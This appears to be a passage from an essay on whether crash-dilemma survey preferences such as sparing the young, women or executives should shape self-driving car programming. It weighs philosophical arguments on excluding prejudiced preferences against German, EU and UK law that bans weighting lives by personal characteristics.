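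Rawls's exclusion is cleaner than Harsanyi's because it does not depend on diagnosing anyone's attitude, but it requires a theory of justice first. Rawls designed his principles for a society's main institutions, not for choosing between crash victims. An engineer applying his rule to the preference for the young would have to decide whether sparing the child is unjust, which is roughly the question the survey was run to answer.

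### Goodin's reasons from within people's own preferences

Goodin hoped to avoid relying on an outside standard. In "Laundering Preferences", a 1986 essay reprinted in his book, he found five reasons for ignoring a preference, all of which come from the preferences themselves or from the decision to count them.

One argument is that people's choices often don't reflect their preferences. People choose with incomplete information, are influenced by how a question is framed, or try to avoid responsibility. In the kidney survey, for example, some respondents were forced to choose when they would rather have tossed a coin. An analyst who ignored those choices would be correcting a measurement without overriding anyone's preferences.

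Another reason is that people have preferences about their own preferences. A man may notice that he favours the rich and wish that he didn't. If officials ignore the favouritism, they respect the preference he endorses. Moral Machine users who spared executives in the dilemmas but then moved the status slider to the middle come close to this case.

Goodin thought that people can also have such second-order preferences without admitting it. His example is the sadist, who finds it more satisfying to humiliate a man than to kick a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity. The sadist's pleasure therefore depends on public policies that respect that dignity. This argument is ingenious but limited. It does not apply to a respondent who thinks that homeless people don't matter but takes no pleasure in their humiliation, because that preference does not depend on anyone recognising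 their dignity.

A fourth reason is reciprocity. People may agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if others do the same. This bargain makes sense for anyone who might become a target, but few executives, for example, expect to need the forbearance of homeless people. Goodin conceded that there are lasting minorities whose forbearance the majority will never need, and that only moral principle can explain why a majority would accept rules protecting them.

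The last argument is that the reason for counting preferences also excludes some of them. Officials count preferences because they respect the people who hold them, and Goodin argued that this commits officials to respecting everyone's dignity, which rules out some preferences. Harsanyi made the same kind of argument from sympathy.

Of the five reasons, those about misreported choices and second-order preferences are the most useful for survey data, because researchers can test them by offering a third answer or a chance to revise. They give little reason to exclude a preference that people stand by, such as the one for less disabled infants. Goodin accepted that his internal reasons might not be enough, and that officials might sometimes have to rely on ideals that the people concerned do not share.

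### Filtering inputs or restricting outputs

Goodin also distinguished output filters from input filters. An output filter blocks certain decisions regardless of the total of people's preferences. Legal rights usually work this way. For example, a constitution can forbid silencing someone even if the majority wants to. An input filter leaves certain preferences out of the total. The legal override in Noothigattu and colleagues' system is an output filter, while deleting answers before estimating any weights is an input filter.

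Goodin preferred input filters for two reasons. First, a government that weighs degrading preferences has already insulted the people they concern, even if a right then prevents the worst result. Second, a preference can still do damage after officials have ruled out the worst option. Suppose the law forbids cars to select victims by status, and a respondent who despises homeless people believes that most jaywalkers are homeless. His contempt still increases how heavily cars count jaywalking against a pedestrian. Lawmakers could forbid cars to consider jaywalking as well, but that would also exclude the views of respondents who simply think pedestrians should obey the signal.

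In 1986 Goodin could find few working examples of input filters. Parliaments already forbid members to insult one another in debate, and he suggested extending this protection to citizens, so that nobody could defend a law in the chamber on racist grounds. Representatives could still vote as their constituents wished. He admitted that this would be "little more than a polite fiction", but thought the gesture would protect people's self-respect. An analyst of survey data has far more power than a parliamentary Speaker because she can delete individual answers, but she doesn't have the racist speech that would show her which ones to delete.

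### Hart's reply and two further objections

H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, disputed the charge of double counting in his 1979 essay "Between Utility and Rights", reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992). Hart argued that real double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. In the swimming pool case, the swimmer and his admiring neighbour have one vote each, and an official who ignored the neighbour would be guilty of "undercounting". The same reasoning applies to Alice and Ben, since five people expressed a preference and the tally was four to one.

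Hart's example was the 1967 reform of English law on homosexuality. He thought it quite possible that heterosexual liberals, who had nothing personal to gain, had tipped the balance against heterosexuals who wanted to keep the old law. He argued that nobody on the losing side could complain that counting the liberals had treated them as less than equals. Dworkin's rule would have produced the same reform, because it also removes the opponents' external preferences and leaves only the preferences of people who wanted the freedom for themselves. That defends the rule's result but does not answer Hart's point that counting the liberals wronged no one.

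For Hart, such decisions are wrong usually because they take away something nobody should lose, however fairly people voted. Many readers will feel this about Ben. If so, excluding the bystanders' preferences expresses a judgment about what sick people are owed rather than correcting an error in the count.

Hart also pointed out that Dworkin's theory would, oddly, give people fewer rights as their society became more tolerant, because it derived rights from the danger that external preferences would tip a vote. Similarly, if filters exist only to counteract prejudice in the data, engineers have no reason to protect homeless people in a country whose respondents happen not to look down on them.

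Chang records that Dworkin later said he meant the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it. His fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarians count preferences because they believe everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so they cannot consistently stay neutral towards a preference for unequal weights.

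Chang doubts that this is a strict contradiction. A utilitarian can think a political theory false and still count the satisfaction its believers would get from seeing it enforced. But he would then become a kind of pollster, making some people worse off to carry out opinions he considers baseless. That seems reason enough to exclude the Nazi's preference. It is a much weaker reason to exclude external preferences that are compatible with equality, such as the wish for a pool among people who admire swimmers.

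A second objection is that excluding malicious preferences may require excluding benevolent ones too. Dworkin's rule tells officials to ignore the bystanders who despise Ben, but also a bystander who wants Ben treated because he is sicker. Michael Winger, a reader, argued in a letter to Dworkin that any case for charity or a welfare programme must depend on external preferences. In his published reply in The New York Review of Books, Dworkin said that there is nothing wrong with holding external preferences and that every liberal has some. His claim was about what officials may offer as a justification. They may argue that a welfare programme is fair, but not that it is justified because most people think it fair, since popularity affects a programme's chance of passing but not its merits.

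The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore both altruism and malice when they are non-affective, meaning they don't affect the person's own happiness. This rule alone would still count the pleasure a sadist gets from other people's pain. Harsanyi kept benevolence and excluded malice, which matches most people's intuitions better, but he could do so only because he had already based his theory on goodwill.

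Finally, ignoring someone's preference may be disrespectful. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker suggested that leaving out external preferences amounts to "half counting" the people who hold them. Goodin replied that Harsanyi's rule excludes nobody from the decision, because it still counts some of each person's preferences. He compared it to John Stuart Mill's refusal to let people sell themselves into slavery, on the grounds that if we respect choices because we respect freedom, we have no reason to respect a choice to give freedom up. Goodin added that officials who launder preferences only disregard a demand, and force nobody to act against his will. This is a fair defence of an analyst who deletes particular answers, but not of one who drops a respondent altogether for always sparing women over men, because that also discards his views on the number of lives at stake and on traffic signals.

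### Applying the arguments to crash surveys

Dworkin's rule excludes external preferences, which are about what happens to other people, and he had in mind people who also have preferences about their own lives. Visitors to the Moral Machine were judging the fate of strangers, so nearly all their answers were external. Applied strictly, the rule would remove the preference for executives, but also the preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets. It would keep only the answers of people who pictured themselves in the crash. For example, it would count the vote of a 25-year-old man who saved the young because he was young, but not that of an 80-year-old woman who saved the young at her own group's expense.

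On Dworkin's view, the preference for saving more lives can be justified without the survey. If five pedestrians and one passenger are in danger and all want to live, their personal preferences favour the pedestrians five to one. An official could also argue directly that saving more people is right. Between a child and a pensioner, the count is one to one, so favouring the child requires a further argument, such as that the child has more years to lose. Dworkin did not think that equal respect always means equal chances. He wrote that if one of his children were dying and the other merely uncomfortable, tossing a coin for the last dose of a drug would not show equal concern. But on his view, the argument about years has to be judged on its merits, and the millions of people who agree with it do not make it stronger.

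Researchers could instead ask people how they themselves want to be treated, which would collect personal preferences in Dworkin's sense. The veil-of-ignorance experiments come close to this, and their results suggest that asking this way would not remove the contested preferences.

Baker proposes a narrower rule than Dworkin's, which would exclude only external preferences that deny the equal worth of persons. The preference for saving more lives would still count. Another narrower option is Dworkin's own burden-of-proof rule, applied only where a despised group stands to lose. The table shows how each rule would treat five survey preferences, with Harsanyi's exclusion of ill will and error and Goodin's appeal to what people endorse on reflection as the alternatives.

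| Preference | Exclude ill will and factual error (Harsanyi) | Exclude denials of equal worth (Baker) | Exclude harm to despised groups unless justified without the prejudice (Dworkin) | Exclude what respondents disown (Goodin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Executives over homeless people | Exclude where contempt is the motive | Exclude if it ranks lives by social worth | Exclude | Exclude |
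| Women over men | Keep | Probably keep | Keep | Exclude |
| Young over old | Keep unless contempt is the motive | Disputed | Depends on how common prejudice against the old is | Keep for many respondents |
| Less disabled over more disabled infants | Keep unless contempt or error is the motive | Disputed | Exclude unless someone supplies an independent argument | Keep |

All four rules keep the preference for saving more lives, and all four can exclude the preference for executives, though applying Harsanyi's and Baker's requires knowing why the respondent held it. The rules differ on the other preferences. Baker's rule can allow many of them, including the preference for women. Chang cites the legal scholar Larry Alexander, who observed that people may believe certain roles belong to men and others to women without thinking that either sex is worth less. A respondent who spares women because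 they think men ought to sacrifice themselves holds a belief of this kind.

A sincere judgment in favour of the young is also probably not the sort of preference these authors wanted to launder. Harsanyi calculated social utility from people's personal preferences alone, and excluded their moral preferences, meaning their judgments of what would be best from an impartial standpoint. A respondent who thinks a car should spare a child because she has had less of her life is making a claim that may be right or wrong, not asking anyone to make him happier. The political philosopher Brian Barry thought it would be eccentric for a utilitarian to count someone else's judgment about social welfare as an ingredient of social welfare.

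If the answers are claims about what is right, it makes more sense to treat them as testimony than as votes. Having no stake in the outcome is then an advantage, as it is for a juror, and double counting is no longer a worry. There is still a case for filtering out prejudice, because contempt, false beliefs and carelessness discredit a witness. But agreement among witnesses is only evidence, and someone has to examine their reasons. Savulescu and colleagues take roughly this approach in CREP, which borrows the word "laundered" for its screening of public preferences. Critics doubt that anyone can do the screening without relying on their own ethics. Screening is even harder with the crash surveys, because a respondent who thought the child had more to lose and one who thought old people were useless both clicked on the same picture.

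## Anti-discrimination law and rules for self-driving cars

Anti-discrimination law largely avoids the problem of unknown motives, because people can break it without meaning any harm. In 1990, Britain's highest court ruled on a case about a married couple, both aged 61, who had gone to a council swimming pool that was free for people of pension age. Women could then draw a state pension at 60 and men only at 65, so the husband had to pay and his wife did not. The council had wanted to help people with low incomes, but the court found that it had discriminated against the husband, because he would have swum for free if he had been a woman. By the same reasoning, a car that spared women over men would discriminate by sex, whatever its designers' motives.

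The pool's rule was direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A protected characteristic is a personal feature, such as sex, race, age or disability, that a law forbids as a basis for unequal treatment. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule doesn't mention a protected characteristic but puts people who have it at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if its maker can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

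Moral Machine participants' preference for sparing fit people over large ones could lead to direct or indirect discrimination. A car that steered towards a wheelchair user because she was disabled would discriminate directly. A car that spared whoever looked more athletic would not consider disability itself, but it would put many disabled people at greater risk, and its maker would have to justify that. Saving lives would be a poor justification, because a fit adult is more likely to survive a collision. Software that tried to minimise deaths would therefore tend to steer towards the athlete.

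The preference for people who cross legally raises a similar issue. Someone who walks slowly because of age or disability may still be in the road when the signal changes. A car that counted this against them would disadvantage them through a neutral rule. The carmaker could at least cite the legitimate aim of encouraging people to obey signals, but a court seems very unlikely to accept risking someone's life as a proportionate way to pursue it.

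However, general anti-discrimination law is poorly suited to crashes. Britain's Equality Act 2010 mainly binds employers, landlords, public authorities and businesses dealing with customers, and a pedestrian is not a customer of the company whose car hits them. Pedestrians therefore depend more on rules written specifically for self-driving cars.

### Which characteristics the law protects

Legislators also disagree about which characteristics to protect. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it lists, so the list is open. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Article 3 of the German constitution guarantees everyone equality before the law and lists particular grounds, which do not include age. The Equality Act has a closed list of nine characteristics. The US state of Michigan is one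 of the few places whose civil rights law covers weight.

| Characteristic | EU Charter | German constitution | UK Equality Act | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a separate act |
| Age | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weight | No | No | No | Yes |
| Wealth | Yes, as "property" | No | No | No |

Disability law gives large people some protection in Europe. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a Danish childminder who said his employer had dismissed him for being obese. The court held that EU law contains no general ban on discrimination because of obesity, but that obesity can count as a disability if it hinders someone's working life over a long period. Homeless people have less protection, since the British list does not include wealth or housing. A homeless person would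 have to argue indirectly, for example that a rule against homeless people disadvantages disabled people more than others.

Such lists reflect the prejudices that legislators have recognised. Savulescu and colleagues point out that almost everyone once believed women should be subordinate to men. A list drawn up then would probably not have included sex.

### The German commission's rules

Germany was the first country to regulate self-driving cars comprehensively. It began in 2016, when the transport minister appointed 14 experts, including professors of law and philosophy, a Catholic bishop, the head of the national motoring club and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, with a former constitutional judge as chair. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, several of which concern crashes. Cars should drive defensively enough to prevent dilemmas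 from arising. If harm is unavoidable, they must damage property or kill animals rather than injure people, which is also what most visitors to the Moral Machine wanted. According to Rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question.

Rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in unavoidable accidents. This rules out following the public's preferences for sparing the young, women and the fit. Social status is not listed, but "any distinction" presumably covers it.

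The rest of rule 9 is harder to apply. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It also forbids those who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who do not. Swerving towards one person to avoid five reduces the number of injuries but also offsets victims, so the rule seems both to allow and to forbid it. Members of the Moral Machine team, writing in Behavioral Scientist, suspected that the commission had combined two contradictory opinions in a single recommendation.

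The commission tried to separate the two by comparing programming to vaccination. A compulsory vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows in advance who they will be, and vaccination lowers everyone's risk. Similarly, software that minimises the number of victims may be in the interest of all road users, including those it later harms, if it lowers the risk to each of them equally.

The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others in an actual emergency. It relied on a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked airliner. Killing the innocent passengers would have reduced them to mere instruments for saving people on the ground. But a car in an emergency only carries out its programming, so it is hard to see how the programming can be acceptable if the result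 is always wrong. The commission answered by comparing the software to an airbag. A death caused by a faulty airbag is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to prevent such deaths.

The commission also considered an exception for cases in which several people are already in immediate danger. If a car with failed brakes is heading for six people in the road and can avoid either five of them or one, it seemed reasonable to the commission to minimise deaths by avoiding the five. But if the one person is standing safely on the pavement, the car must not turn towards her. The members could not agree on this exception and recommended further study.

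The vaccination comparison offers a reason to be lenient about rules based on numbers and strict about rules based on age, although the commission did not spell it out. A rule that favours children lowers their risk partly by raising the risk to older people, so it fails the condition that everyone must benefit equally. That condition is hard to meet even for rules based on numbers, because a car that spares larger groups protects schoolchildren walking together better than a pensioner who usually crosses alone.

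### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

In 2021, Germany's parliament turned part of this into law by adding section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. A car without a driver must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority. If human lives are in danger whichever way the car goes, it must not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

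The German federal government explained the provision in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It wanted to follow the commission and based the rule on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. It argued that lawmakers could not settle individual dilemmas in advance and should set only a general framework for programmers.

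Section 1e does not settle whether a car may steer towards one person to avoid five, because the legislators left out both the ban on offsetting victims and the permission to reduce the number of injuries. The duty to reduce harm suggests that it may, and the number of victims is not a personal characteristic. But most German legal scholars think that the constitutional guarantee of human dignity forbids weighing lives against one another.

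The ban on weighting is also unclear because the Act does not define personal characteristics. The bill gives age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples, so race and wealth probably count too, but crossing against a signal is conduct and may not count. The ban applies only when lives are in danger, whereas the commission's rule covered all unavoidable accidents. Read literally, section 1e therefore does not stop a car from using age to choose whom to injure when no one's life is at risk.

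Section 1e also does not address indirect discrimination. Under a heading on equality between men and women, the German federal government asserted that the law provides no basis for hidden disadvantage. But software that detected short pedestrians later than tall ones would put children and many women at greater risk without giving anyone's life a lower weight.

A self-driving car still has to recognise age. German traffic law requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help, and section 1e requires self-driving cars to obey the traffic rules for drivers. The software must notice that a pedestrian is a child in time to prevent an accident, but ignore the child's age if it has to choose between lives. To get approval, the manufacturer must formally declare that the car meets the requirements. Where the authorities could not yet test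 a technical requirement, the government was willing to accept the declaration alone for a transitional period.

Manufacturers have said little in public about choosing between people. In 2016, a Mercedes-Benz safety manager suggested that the company's cars would put their occupants first. After an outcry, its parent company, Daimler, replied that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. Under a 2022 German decree, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering people outside must not treat those people's lives as less important.

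### Rules in the European Union and Britain

Kirchmair, in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes the EU as following Germany's example in August 2022. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. In almost the same words as Germany's section 1e, it forbids any weighting by personal characteristics when risk to human life is unavoidable. It also forbids cars from prioritizing their occupants' lives over those of people outside.

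The next paragraph of the regulation adds that a car's strategy for avoiding or mitigating collisions should take account of road users' vulnerability. This probably refers to how people are travelling, since the regulation elsewhere gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users. But an 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact, and a car that steered away from the older person for that reason would be using age to judge vulnerability. The regulation also lists wheelchair users among the road users a car must detect, and their vulnerability is hard to separate from their disability. The ban on weighting is mandatory, while the paragraph on vulnerability uses only "should", so the ban presumably prevails in a conflict.

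In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) advise manufacturers and approval authorities on behalf of the European Commission's research centre. They discuss at length how a manufacturer might set an acceptable rate of fatal accidents, but offer no guidance on the part of the regulation that covers emergencies.

Until recently, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds safety requirements for automated valet parking so that the EU can lift this limit for cars that park themselves. The ban on weighting by personal characteristics still applies to these cars. However, they move very slowly in parking areas, where a choice between two deaths is least likely to arise.

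Before the EU had binding rules, an independent expert group chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the psychologists behind the Moral Machine, wrote *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) for the European Commission. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, and concentrated on how cars distribute risk over many journeys. It recommended that cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists where this is necessary to give them the same protection as other road users. Examining risk over many journeys is better suited to finding indirect discrimination than regulating individual crashes. Accident statistics could show that wheelchair users suffer more than their share of collisions, even if the software has no rule about them.

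Britain has not yet adopted a comparable rule. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Act does not forbid weighting people's safety by personal characteristics. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and aims to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. In writing the principles, the transport secretary must consider their effect on people with characteristics protected by the Equality Act, but this duty does not guarantee any particular rule. A car could also meet a standard based on average safety while being more dangerous than a good driver to people in wheelchairs.

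### The clash over age

The public and the German experts disagree most directly about age. Many people still prefer to spare the young even when they can choose a neutral answer. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving banned that preference without exception. In explaining rule 9, the commission discusses sacrifice and numbers but makes no separate argument about age.

The ban is stricter than ordinary equality law. In Britain and the EU, an employer can sometimes justify treating people differently by age, for example by setting a retirement age, but has no such general defence for direct discrimination by race. Someone who wants cars to favour children could therefore argue that the law already allows distinctions by age when there is a good reason. But a retirement age doesn't kill anyone, and it eventually applies to everyone who works long enough.

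In Behavioral Scientist, the Moral Machine team accepted that experts need not follow the public on age. They argued that officials who reject a popular preference should expect a reaction and think carefully about how to explain their decision. Where experts disagree, they suggested, public opinion might break the tie. This could help settle whether cars should save the larger group, since the German commission was divided on that question and the public strongly favours saving more people. It does not help with age, because the commission reported no disagreement there.

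The reaction may also be milder than the survey suggests, since cars programmed to single out the old provoked outrage in experiments. But the German ban only covers what cars must ignore. If a car must hit either a child or a pensioner, section 1e does not specify whether it should stay on course or choose at random, and people judge these rules differently.

The philosopher John Harris would give the survey no role. He called the Moral Machine useless, and compared it to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. He also argued that nobody should discuss killing innocent road users without considering the law, and cited the English case of shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate their cabin boy and were charged with murder despite their desperate need.

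Paulo and colleagues reply that the case concerns what individuals did in an emergency, whereas rules for cars concern situations that lawmakers can consider in advance. They also point out that legislatures can change the law and may take public preferences into account when they do. A preference is not immoral merely because it conflicts with the law, since some laws are immoral. Rejecting the preference for children therefore requires a reason beyond the fact that German law forbids it.

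This is correct but incomplete. Paulo and colleagues accept that constitutional rights limit what a majority can enact, and in Germany that limit may determine whether the law can adopt the preference for sparing children. If the ban on weighting by age follows from human dignity, no ordinary majority can repeal it, because the constitution protects dignity even against amendment. If the ban is only a policy that parliament chose in 2021, a later parliament could allow cars to favour children. The bill cites dignity but does not show that the guarantee requires a ban on considering age.

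Paulo and colleagues also think that majorities should have less say when they vote against an identifiable minority. Their example is a population in which 70% of people are elderly and vote that cars should save the elderly. The Moral Machine's visitors were disproportionately young, but the older ones also favoured the young, so the result was not simply one age group voting for itself. When a majority would sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons, Paulo and colleagues say only that lawmakers must be able to dismiss the preference "somehow".

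## Testing each preference against several ethical theories

Lawmakers who keep some public preferences and dismiss others need a way to choose between them. One simple method is to keep the strongest. Awad and colleagues came close to this when they described the preferences for saving humans, saving more lives and saving the young as building blocks for discussions of machine ethics. They thought the preferences for pedestrians and for staying on course were too weak to matter much for policy. But they accepted that policymakers might reject even the three strongest preferences, and the team later wrote in Behavioral Scientist that nobody should hand the answers to engineers to program into cars.

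Savulescu and colleagues point out that the ranking changes from region to region. In the Eastern cluster, respondents cared more about sparing legal crossers than about sparing the young. In the Southern cluster, they favoured people of high status almost as strongly as the young. A lawmaker would have to choose between the world's strongest preferences and those of her own country, and she couldn't make that choice by comparing how strong the preferences are. The cutoff is also arbitrary. Worldwide, status tied with lawfulness just below the top three, so a lawmaker who kept the top five preferences instead would have cars favour people of high status.

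A more serious objection to keeping the strongest preferences is that a strong preference can be plainly wrong. Savulescu and colleagues think it very likely that many people would rather save members of their own ethnic group or religion, and say that lawmakers should ignore a preference for one's own ethnic group, however strong. That approach looks safe with the Moral Machine data only because the designers left out ethnicity and religion.

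John Harris would ignore the survey altogether. He found it outrageous that decisions about who dies might become a matter of "mere individual 'preference'". In his view, a solution to a moral dilemma has to show how someone weighed the circumstances and give persuasive reasons for preferring one outcome, which a count of clicks cannot do. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, agrees with Harris that reasons are needed, but not that moral theory alone should settle policy.

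One difficulty is that moral theorists disagree. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Utilitarians would divert it. Some philosophers who think certain acts are wrong regardless of their consequences would not divert it. Strict egalitarians should presumably flip a coin, which gives all six people a 50% chance of survival. A policymaker who had to follow moral theory could pick the theory that matched what she already believed.

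Philosophers also base their theories partly on their own intuitions about particular cases, and experiments suggest that framing affects those intuitions too. Savulescu and colleagues warn that ignoring the public risks replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Harris, for example, holds that people who want to go on living have equal claims to be saved, which Savulescu takes to mean tossing a coin between a lifeboat with one sailor and a lifeboat with five. Only two of the 109 people in the lifeboat survey would have tossed a coin to choose between one life and five.

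### How CREP works

Savulescu and colleagues designed Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) to use both the survey and the theories. They adapted it from reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method for working out one's moral views, in which a person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and revises either until they fit together. In CREP, the judgments come from the public, and a group that may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and lay people makes the comparison. The group's members are supposed to represent the public, so they must set aside their own intuitions about the cases. They don't try to work out which ethical theory is true, because they only have to recommend a policy.

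Researchers first collect public views from surveys, focus groups and citizens' juries, along with the views of experts, and screen them. They check whether the answers change with the wording, the order of the questions or the respondent's mood, whether respondents understood the question and had time to think, and whether the respondents represent the whole population. They also look for prejudice. If only the colour of a victim's skin explained a preference, they could discard it without consulting any ethical theory. They give extra weight to preferences that experts share with the public.

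Savulescu and colleagues argue that the deliberators should also trust what people do over what they say. They cite a survey in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Some of this gap may come from who gets tested, since women who would never end a pregnancy have less reason to seek a diagnosis. Trusting behaviour is also risky in a filter against prejudice, because people act on biases that they sincerely reject. An employer who believes in equal treatment may still reject black applicants more often than white ones, and giving his conduct more weight than his words would let that bias through the filter.

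In the second stage, the deliberators compare each remaining preference with several ethical theories and with principles and guidelines such as professional codes. The more of these support a preference, the more it should shape policy, partly because people who disagree about ethics can then accept the policy for different reasons. If all or most reasonable theories reject a preference, the deliberators drop it, however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for a popular preference that some theories support and others reject.

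### Screening the Moral Machine data

Savulescu and colleagues decided that the Moral Machine data passed the first stage. They acknowledged that the visitors were self-selected and mostly young men, but were reassured that no trait in the questionnaire, such as sex or age, reversed any of the nine preferences. They were therefore "reasonably confident" that these were "genuine global preferences".

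This conclusion is too strong, because the questionnaire covered only people who visited the site. Awad and colleagues were more cautious, warning policymakers not to treat their data as "the final word on societal preferences".

The check for framing effects was also too narrow. Visitors who relied on written descriptions had stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures, but Savulescu and colleagues reported no difference. Awad and colleagues did find the same three clusters of countries when they looked only at visitors who used the pictures. The comparison also did not test the effect of offering only two answers. Bigman and Gray had published evidence a year earlier that the preferences for women, fit people and executives mostly disappear when respondents have a third answer. By CREP's own standard, the deliberators should have discarded these three preferences before consulting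 any theory.

### Results for number, sex, age and disability

Savulescu and colleagues then took four preferences to the second stage. Three came from the Moral Machine, and the fourth, a preference for less disabled people, came from the lifeboat survey. They thought a worldwide survey would probably find the same preference. They compared each of the four with utilitarianism, with a simplified contractualism that favours whatever people would choose behind the veil of ignorance, and with Kantianism. Kantians believe that human dignity forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others, and Savulescu and colleagues treated the German ban on distinctions by personal features as an application of this view.

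Utilitarians would save five people over one. Behind the veil of ignorance, someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has an 83% chance of surviving if the car always saves the larger group, and a 50% chance if it tosses a coin. The philosopher John Taurek argued for the coin because it gives everyone an equal chance of surviving, and strict Kantians might agree. But two of the three theories and nearly all of the public favour saving more lives, so there is a strong case for letting this preference shape policy.

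Savulescu and colleagues found that all three theories reject the preference for sparing women. Kantians would ignore sex as a personal feature, utilitarians would see no reliable link between sex and wellbeing, and contractualists would want an equal chance for each sex. The last two arguments are less decisive than they look. Women live several years longer than men on average, so a utilitarian would slightly favour them unless small differences in expected life don't count. Contractualists need some further commitment to equal treatment because, as with the infants who differed only in disability, someone behind the veil of ignorance has the same chance of surviving whether the car always spares women or tosses a coin.

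Kantians also reject the preference for sparing the young, whereas utilitarians support it and contractualists probably would. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that perhaps only large differences in age should matter. A car might then spare a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

They tentatively treat disability in the same way. Someone behind the veil might toss a coin between a blind person and a sighted one, but would save a normally conscious person over a permanently unconscious one. For cars, this comes close to ignoring disability, because a permanently unconscious person will hardly ever be crossing a road. The disabled people a car meets are more likely to be using a wheelchair or a white cane.

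### Extending the test to status and fitness

Savulescu and colleagues did not test the preferences for executives and for fit people, so applying CREP to these preferences goes beyond their paper. Both should fail the first stage, because most respondents drop them when they can give a neutral answer.

If the deliberators missed this and took status to the second stage, Kantians would reject the preference, but some utilitarians might accept it. Homeless people tend to die younger than executives and have harder lives, so saving the executive would preserve more wellbeing on average. Someone behind the veil who cared only about expected years of life would make the same choice. Other utilitarians would reply that cars that chose this way would frighten and humiliate people who already have very little. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to helping the worst off, might even favour the homeless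 person. So the second stage might not remove the preference that seems easiest to condemn, and CREP would depend on the screening to remove it.

Utilitarianism gives no clear answer on whether to spare fit people, because they are more likely to survive a collision but probably have more years to lose. Suppose an athlete has 45 years left and a 50% chance of dying if hit, and a large man has 40 years left and a 60% chance. The expected loss is 22.5 years of life if the car hits the athlete and 24 if it hits the large man, so a utilitarian would steer towards the athlete, against the public's preference. Slightly different figures would reverse the answer.

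| Preference | Do respondents stand by it? | Utilitarians | Contractualists | Kantians | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Yes | For | For | Against, on a strict reading | Keep |
| Women over men | No | Against | Against | Against | Discard |
| Young over old | Many do | For | Probably for | Against | Open, perhaps only for large gaps |
| Less disabled over more disabled | Yes, in one small survey | Depends on wellbeing | For only if the disability is very severe | Against | Open, perhaps only for severe disability |
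| Executives over homeless people (extension) | No | Divided | Divided | Against | Discard at screening |
| Fit over large (extension) | No | Depends on the crash | Depends on the crash | Against | Discard at screening |

### The arguments over age

The theories split on age, so a decision depends on the arguments behind them. The most familiar argument for favoring the young is that they have more life ahead. Savulescu compares a 20-year-old who will live for another 60 years with a 60-year-old who will live for another 20. Someone with an equal chance of being either can expect 30 more years if doctors always save the younger patient, but only 20 if they toss a coin. But this argument also counts against anyone with a short life expectancy, including many people who are poor or ill, so anyone who uses it to defend favoring the young needs a reason to apply it to age alone.

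Some people care more about how much life a person has already had. In a survey on allocating ventilators, Savulescu and his co-workers found strong support for saving the younger of two patients even when both would live equally long afterwards. If a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old would each live another 20 years with treatment, utilitarians have no reason to prefer either. Savulescu suggests that the younger patient deserves those years more because they have had less of a good life. Under Harris's more limited "fair innings" argument, everyone has an equal claim to life-saving treatment until about 70 and a weaker claim after that, so the 35-year-old and the 50-year-old would have equal claims.

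Ronald Dworkin, who proposed excluding external preferences, thought that an adolescent's death is worse than an infant's because it frustrates the plans, hopes and love that she and others have invested in her life. Savulescu notes that this kind of argument gives the most value to people in their thirties or forties. It therefore doesn't support the preferences of Moral Machine visitors, who spared babies and small children most often.

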